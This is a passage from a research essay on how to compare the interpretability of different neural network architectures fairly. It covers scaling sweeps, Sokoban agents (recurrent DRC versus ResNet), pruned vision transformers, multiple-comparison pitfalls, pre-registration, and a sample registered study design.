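The team then trained a diffusion model with the module at 8 billion parameters. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models. They compared its benchmark scores with those of other developers' models, which doesn't isolate how much the module lowers performance at that size. A comparison with an otherwise identical model without the module would.

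They measured interpretability in four ways:

| Metric | What it measures | Does training target it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting named concepts in new text | Yes |
| Independence loss | Overlap between the named and unnamed parts | Yes |
| Concept contribution | Share of the output scores that comes from k and u | Indirectly |
| Concept alignment | How well a concept's top words fit its name, as rated by a language model | No |

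All four measures improved with compute in both families that have the module. They can't be computed for the plain families, because each one refers to k, u or the concept directions. The sweep therefore compares capability across all four families, but it can't show whether the module makes a model more interpretable than a plain transformer with the same loss. It does show that larger models with the module are better at what the module was built to do. Concept alignment is the most informative measure because no part of the training objective directly rewards it.

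The concept labels are attached to the text, so researchers could use a shared measure for all four families. They could train probes for the same concepts on each family's hidden states and compare the results at equal loss.

At a fixed compute budget, larger models did better on concept loss and independence loss, while models trained on more text did better on alignment. The ranking of two models with the same compute can therefore depend on the metric. Fits based on compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in the scores, while fits that treated model size and amount of training text separately explained between 62% and 94%. The 8-billion-parameter model's independence loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted from compute but worse than the 0.62 predicted from size and text.

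This loss had also risen sharply in the last third of the model's training. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that masked too much of the text late in the run and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. A smooth curve through finished models can hide such changes during training.

### Choosing what to vary

The plot's horizontal axis is solve rate, but researchers still have to decide how to produce agents with different solve rates. They could vary the number of parameters, the training compute, the compute per move or the number of thinking steps.

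Parameter count is a poor guide to computation in a recurrent agent, which uses the same weights repeatedly. DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) have equally many parameters, although DRC(1,9) runs its layer nine times per move. The last column below is an estimate based on the architectures and parameter counts that Taufeeque and colleagues report. It covers the ResNet's convolutions and the DRCs' recurrent layers:

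| Agent | Parameters | Multiplications per move |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99M | about 15M |
| DRC(3,3) | 1.29M | about 134M |
| ResNet | 3.07M | about 143M |

DRC(3,3) has only 30% more parameters than DRC(1,1) but does nine times as much computation per move. The ResNet has 2.4 times as many parameters as DRC(3,3) but does only about 7% more computation. Nearly two thirds of DRC(3,3)'s parameters are in a dense layer that follows the recurrent layers, runs once per move and is not used in the box-direction probe.

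Training compute is the natural thing to vary for a team with a fixed budget. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, show how to do this for agents, although they measured only capability. They trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. Their measure of size is M, the number of operations for each frame of the game, so that total compute is

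C = M · D,

where D is the number of frames. They used six budgets, varied the width of the network at each, and trained ten seeds of every configuration. The best M grew roughly as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, it was therefore best to make the agent about 2.7 times larger and train it on about 3.7 times as many frames.

The best batch size also grew with compute. A sweep that used the same settings for every size would handicap some agents, possibly more in one architecture than the other. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by first fitting how the best settings change with compute, then using the predicted settings in the main sweep.

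They also replaced average reward with a chess-style rating, in which two agents play the same levels and the one with the higher reward on a level wins it. This rating rose more predictably with compute than average reward did. In Sokoban, a rating based on reward would penalize the DRC for pacing in circles, since every move lowers the reward. Counting a win only when one agent solves a level that the other fails would avoid this.

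Thinking steps change an agent's skill without changing its weights, so they are easy to vary. But the effect differs between agents. Bush and colleagues found that five thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels, but DRC(1,9) only 0.8%. A ResNet gains nothing from them. The steps also give a DRC time to improve its plan, which raises its probe score directly. Varying them is useful for studying one recurrent agent, but it can't produce comparable curves for two architectures.

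For the DRC and the ResNet, the simplest choice is to vary width and keep the number of layers and passes fixed, as Gao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues did. This changes the computation per move in both architectures but not how often the DRC reuses its layers. But doubling the width of DRC(3,3) would also double the inputs to its probe from 192 to 384, so the sweep would need a measure that accounts for probe size, such as description length.

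### A sweep of Sokoban agents

No published study appears to have plotted interpretability against capability for several sizes of two agent architectures. The CoinRun diversity experiment produced such a curve with 14 agents, but they all had the same architecture.

The closest attempt in Sokoban is by Bush and colleagues, who probed three shapes of DRC and a 24-block ResNet. They studied one training run of each. DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, had trained for longer than the other two DRCs, and its probes were trained on 3,000 episodes instead of 500. The ResNet can't be placed on the plot because it has no published solve rate. Bush and colleagues intended these experiments as a preliminary check that other agents also plan, and the results support that.

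A proper sweep would take relatively little compute. Training DRC(3,3) for two billion steps takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training the ResNet takes about as many. A sweep over five widths of each architecture, with five seeds per width and computation per move ranging from a quarter to four times its current value, would require 50 runs and about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is roughly one five-hundredth of the compute that Madsen and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model.

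The dollar cost depends on how efficiently the hardware runs such small networks. An H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the sweep used only 1% of that capacity, it would take about 4,400 chip-hours and cost around $13,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Ten seeds would double this. Simulating the game and tuning the settings for each width would add more.

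Researchers could also get several training lengths out of each run by using a method from Madsen and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for most of a run, then returned to several points along it and trained a copy from each with a falling learning rate. Each copy is a finished model, unlike an ordinary mid-run checkpoint. This takes much less compute than a separate run for each length.

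Interpreting 50 agents could take more work than training them. Fitting probes takes little compute, but the pruning method of Gao and colleagues, with 256 runs for each model and task, would need 12,800 runs for a single task. Nobody could study every agent as closely as the path-channel researchers studied DRC(3,3). Researchers could use automated scores for the full curves and study a few pairs of agents by hand, choosing pairs with equal solve rates at both ends of the shared range. If people found the higher-scoring agent in each pair easier to understand, the automated curves would be more credible.

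## Fixing the measures before seeing the results

Even if researchers match two agents on solve rate or plot whole curves, they can still conclude that either agent is more interpretable if they choose the interpretability measure after seeing the scores. A study of pruned vision models shows how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of measure.

### One comparison, several verdicts

*Sparse but Not Simpler* appeared in March 2026, and a November revision changed much of it. Both versions test whether a vision transformer becomes easier to interpret when most of its weights are removed. The March version compared a dense DeiT-III, which classifies ImageNet photographs, with copies that had 10% to 70% of their weights removed. For each of 100 image categories, learned on/off switches on every node were used to find a small circuit that could still recognize the category.

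| March results | Dense | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit edges, share of the original network's | 32.4% | 12.9% |
| Circuit nodes, share of all nodes | 29.0% | 41.6% |
| Circuit accuracy | 89.1% | 89.6% |

The pruned model's circuits have 2.5 times fewer edges than the dense model's but more nodes, so whether it seems easier to interpret depends on which is counted. The lower edge count is also weak evidence of simpler circuits, because pruning had already removed 70% of the edges throughout the model. The circuits contain about 43% of the remaining edges, a larger share than in the dense model. Pruning did not consistently make neurons or sparse-autoencoder features more selective, or maps of which pixels mattered to a decision more faithful.

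The November version added a control. The pruned models had trained for two more epochs to recover their accuracy, so the revision gave an unpruned copy the same extra training:

| November results | Dense original | Dense, extra training | 70% pruned, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well single units separate categories | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Insertion score of pixel maps | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |

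The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as pixels are restored to a blank image in the order the map ranks them. Higher is better in both rows. The pruned model has worse units and better maps than the original, but both results reverse when it is compared with the copy that had the same extra training. Even with that control, the result for units differs between models. In DeiT-B, another vision transformer, pruning made the units worse than the control's.

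The revision also compared circuits at equal fidelity to the full model. The gap in nodes shrank from more than 12 points to less than one, with about 15% of nodes in the dense circuits and 15.6–15.9% in the pruned ones. Even this small gap depends on how the circuits are extracted. The next table shows how many more nodes the circuits of one 90%-pruned model have than the dense model's, in percentage points:

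| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training images | Sorted by category: +6.1 | Shuffled: +1.5 |
| How to match fidelity | Raw agreement: −0.5 | Agreement beyond chance: +0.8 |
| Rescaling by layer normalization | Free: −2.3 | Restricted: +0.3 |

The negative differences and the +0.3 could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who tried only one option per row could have reported either that pruning greatly enlarges circuits or that it slightly shrinks them, and few readers would think to ask about the order of the images.

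### How the choices multiply

A comparison of Sokoban agents offers at least as much freedom. Counting only options that have already come up for these agents or for similar networks:

| Measure | Options | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan probe | 3 sets of layers × 2 patch sizes × 2 probe types × 3 scores × 3 level sets | 108 |
| Ablation | 3 replacement values × 3 units × 2 ways to normalize × 3 level sets | 54 |
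| Circuit size | 3 replacement values × 3 error thresholds × 2 units of size × 3 level sets | 54 |

That makes 216 analyses, most of which a reviewer would accept.

Suppose that two architectures don't differ at all, and that researchers test them on 12 independent measures at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A team that hopes the DRC will win has a 26% chance of finding at least one measure on which it wins significantly.

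Real measures are correlated, which changes the result in two ways. The figures below assume 12 normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair:

| Correlation | Chance of any false result | Average number of false results, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5% | 12 |

When measures are correlated, a false result on at least one of them is less likely, but false results tend to occur together. Three measures that all favour the DRC may reflect the same accident of training, so their agreement can look like stronger evidence than it is.

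We don't know how correlated interpretability measures are in agents. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the changes that pruning caused in different measures were only weakly correlated across categories, with none of the 24 correlations above 0.27. If measures of agents are as weakly correlated, 46% is close to the true figure for 12 different measures. Probes on neighbouring layers are probably much more correlated.

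Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.4% per test, keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. But it makes real differences harder to detect, and it works only if the researchers count every analysis they tried.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can change a conclusion. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives an object, and varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers matter and how many parts are involved.

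Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in the early layers (41% of combinations), and the next most common in the late layers (28%). The metric was the most influential choice, but 59% of pairs that used the same metric still disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

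These percentages depend on which options went into the grid, and they come from one model and one task. They also describe claims about a single network. A comparison of two networks could vary less across the options if each choice shifts both scores equally, or more if some choices favor one architecture.

### Pre-registration and registered reports

Researchers pre-register a study by publishing their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the results. A third party, such as the Open Science Framework, stores the plan with a date. Researchers can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were planned in advance.

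In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the experiment is run, and a journal or conference accepts the paper based on its question and design. This also protects null results, which might otherwise go unpublished. Registered reports take more organizing, because someone has to find qualified reviewers for an experiment that hasn't been run.

Machine learning has tried this on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes papers that are peer reviewed without any experimental results, usually called registered reports. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 papers, and the next year's volume, as listed in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), contains three. Judging by their titles, none of these papers compares the interpretability of architectures.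 *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues did not require pre-registration, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that they encourage or require it for experiments with AI agents.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a lighter procedure with two forms. Researchers complete the first before training any model, fixing the question, data, metrics and baselines. They complete the second after tuning but before they use the test data, recording the final model and any changes to the first form. This suits machine learning, where researchers can rarely specify a model before trying a few.

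Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the forms in 90-minute sessions while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. The forms made the students think about their choices. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, and kept to it despite later preferring the most common answer. But three of the six had not fully grasped why test data could be used only once. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, they described steps that would have reused the test data.

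### Pre-registered interpretability studies

Several interpretability studies from 2026 registered at least part of their analysis:

| Study | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mahale | Circuits in GPT-2 small | Three of four registered outcomes went as expected, and one was rejected |
| *Before the Choice* (2026) | Whether a probe can read an option that a language model did not choose | The main prediction failed |
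| Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* | Whether language models compute intermediate values | One test failed its own check and was replaced |
| *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) | Similarity of representations across models | The appendix lists every prediction, including the failures |
| *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) | Automated scoring of neuron explanations | The appendix logs each departure from the plan |

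Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible result, so that neither could be written up as a surprise. The paper also reports that one of the seven circuit-finding methods crashed every time and that the threshold rule discarded 52% of the remaining combinations.

*FlyHack* (2026) is a borderline case. It tests mechanistic claims on a model of fly vision wired according to a map of real neural connections. The predictions were written into the experiment scripts, but no outside party dated them. Most of the listed predictions failed. One was that at least 35 of 50 models would show a certain reversal, but only two did. Predictions written to suit known results don't usually fail this often, so the record is fairly credible even without an outside date.

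None of these studies compares agent architectures, and no published comparison of a recurrent agent with a feedforward one appears to have been pre-registered.

### A sample registration

A registration for DRC(3,3) against the nine-block ResNet might read as follows. The numbers are suggestions that pilot runs could change.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | At equal solve rates, a linear probe reads future box pushes more easily from DRC(3,3) than from the ResNet. |
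| Seeds | Train 20 new copies of each and pair them at random. ResNets train for two billion steps. DRCs get a shorter run, about 300 million steps, with a complete learning-rate schedule. |
| Equal skill | The 90% interval for the difference in average solve rate on 10,000 medium levels lies within ±2 points. |
| Primary measure | The share of label bits that the probe saves (online code), on medium levels that both agents in a pair solve. |
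| Probe class and width | Linear, one square, all layers: 192 inputs for the DRC and 1,024 for the ResNet, with equally many labelled squares. |
| Equivalence margin | Differences under 3 percentage points of bits saved are too small to matter. |
| Secondary measures | The score at every layer; the score with 192 inputs for both agents; the score on shuffled labels; the score of 20 further DRCs trained for two billion steps. |
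| Unit of ablation | Everything the probe reads about box pushes, removed from all layers at every step. The control removes equally many random directions. |
| Raters | Four people predict box pushes from pictures of channels, without seeing the agent's name, layer numbers or solve rate. At the end they guess each agent's architecture. |
| Stopping rule | Fit no probe until every run has ended. Add no runs afterwards. Replace a run only if it crashes. |
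| No verdict | The solve rates still differ after one adjustment to the DRC's training length, or the probe fails a check on a network whose plan is known. |

The verdict depends on the 90% interval for the average difference in the primary measure, DRC minus ResNet:

| Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −3 and +3 | No difference that matters; counts against the claim |
| Otherwise, entirely above zero | Supports the claim |
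| Otherwise, entirely below zero | Counts against the claim |
| Anything else | Unresolved |

The margin and the number of seeds have to be chosen together. If copies of the same agent vary with a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), 20 pairs give an interval of about ±1.6 points. The study would then have roughly an 85% chance of showing no difference if there is none, and roughly a 90% chance of supporting the claim if the true difference is three points in the DRC's favour. With 10 pairs, the chance of confirming that there is no difference falls below 40%, and most such studies would be inconclusive.

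The 60 runs would take about half the compute of the 50-run sweep of model sizes and cost around $7,000, assuming the same hardware and prices.

The primary measure is bits saved instead of F1 because the two probes differ in width. The raters predict pushes instead of judging whether a channel makes sense. They also guess the architecture to test the blinding, which was incomplete in the CoinRun ratings. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, their predictions should be given less weight.

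The plan also meets most of the standards that Barez and colleagues set for probing studies, which include control baselines, the simplest adequate probe, results for every layer, a causal test and several seeds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that a study should name the quantity it estimates and state the uncertainty of the estimate. Here that quantity is the effect of architecture at a fixed solve rate, and we use the 20 longer DRC runs to estimate the total effect.

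Even with the measures registered in advance, a clear result would not isolate the effect of memory. The matched DRCs would train for about a seventh as long as the ResNets, so training length could also explain a difference.

### Is the field ready for this?

One objection is that interpretability is still exploratory. Nobody could have registered the discovery that some channels of a DRC store paths, because nobody knew to look for them. One of the students in Hofman and colleagues' trial had a similar worry about past work on transformers, then realized it was exploratory and didn't need registering.

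Researchers could explore the published DRC(3,3) and ResNet freely, trying every layer and probe, and then run confirmatory tests on agents from new training runs. This approach suits agents well because training another one for Sokoban costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, whereas a medical researcher may never get a second group of patients.

The confirmatory agents can be used only once. When its main prediction failed, *Before the Choice* treated the test data as used up and set up a separate study to find out why. The prediction could have failed because the information was absent from the activations or because the probe could not read it. A registered null result about the ResNet's plan would be just as ambiguous without a check that the probe works.

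Another objection is that nobody yet knows which measures are good, so registering one may commit researchers to a poor choice. They can instead report all reasonable analyses, as Mahale did, and show how often each architecture comes out ahead. If the DRC led in 200 of the 216 analyses, the choice of measure would hardly matter, but if it led in 120, no single analysis would settle the question.

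Such a count is not a significance test, since all 216 analyses use the same agents. The analyses also vary in quality, and 108 of them are variants of one probe. Pooling can even reverse a result. Across all sizes, Mahale's circuits gave less consistent claims than random circuits did (73% disagreement against 68%), but at equal sizes they gave more consistent ones (27% against 42%). Mahale had registered the pooled comparison, but reported both and explained why the pooled direction was misleading. This is a better use of a registration than defending a comparison because it was registered.

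Researchers can also assume too much when they choose a measure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit can have several interpretations, so a registered question about whether two agents use "the same circuit" may have no definite answer. Circuit size is a safer measure. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, two extractions from the same model with the same settings matched in number of nodes, although the nodes themselves overlapped only partly (a similarity of 0.65 out of 1).

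### Testing measures on known mechanisms

Fixing a measure in advance prevents researchers from picking a flattering one after seeing the results. The most serious objection is that the registered measure can still be a poor stand-in for what they care about, as Hofman and colleagues acknowledge.

The remedy is to try the measure on networks where the answer is known. Shalev Merin did this for language models solving short arithmetic problems. One test was meant to detect whether a model had computed an intermediate value by checking whether its activations tracked the operation in the problem, such as plus or minus. The test failed to detect the value one token before the model wrote it down, when the model must already have computed it. Probes at that token could read random functions of the two input numbers almost perfectly, so their success in reading the correct function did not show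 that the model had computed it.

Shalev Merin replaced the test with one based on shares of variance, froze it, and tried it on held-out cases. It detected the computed value in two models and gave no false alarms in 420 artificial cases without one. However, in small transformers trained for the purpose, it also responded at positions where the value was present but the model did not use it, so it can't replace an intervention.

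Ordinary probes did badly on an even simpler check, which was to read a digit copied from the question. The digit was present at the end of the prompt, since comparing prompts that differed only in that digit recovered it at least 79% of the time on average in all four models. A standard probe with a modest amount of training data read it at most 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If such traces stand out more in one architecture than in another, a failed probe on one of them is weak evidence that the information is missing.

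Nonsense tasks like Drori's are also useful. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, circuits trained on labels could learn to assign images of an unrelated category to the target category with 93% accuracy, using 19% of the dense model's nodes, even though the model follows no such rule. The revision therefore trained circuits to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels.

One check for the Sokoban agents would need no new theory. It is to take the 192 activations that a DRC probe reads at each square, pad them with zeros to 1,024, and mix them with a fixed rotation. This leaves the plan exactly as available to the probe as before, so any change in the probe's score estimates how much width alone affects the measure.

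The other is to unroll the DRC. A researcher could write out its three passes per move as nine separate layers with copied weights. The two versions compute the same numbers, so they play identically. Probes on all the activations should do equally well on both, but removing one of the nine layers would do less damage than removing one of the original three. Any measure that gives the two versions different scores reflects how the researcher divides up the network, and the same bias could affect a comparison with the ResNet.

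*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests going further by using hand-written weights that carry out a known algorithm, and a shared set of thoroughly understood networks for testing new methods. A hand-built Sokoban planner could store its plan in one channel or spread it over fifty, and a good measure of readability should tell these apart. Failing this test would be more informative than passing it, because a measure that can't rank two networks whose workings are known shouldn't be trusted to rank a DRC and a ResNet. A measure that passes may still not work on trained agents, whose plans are probably messier than anything a person would write.
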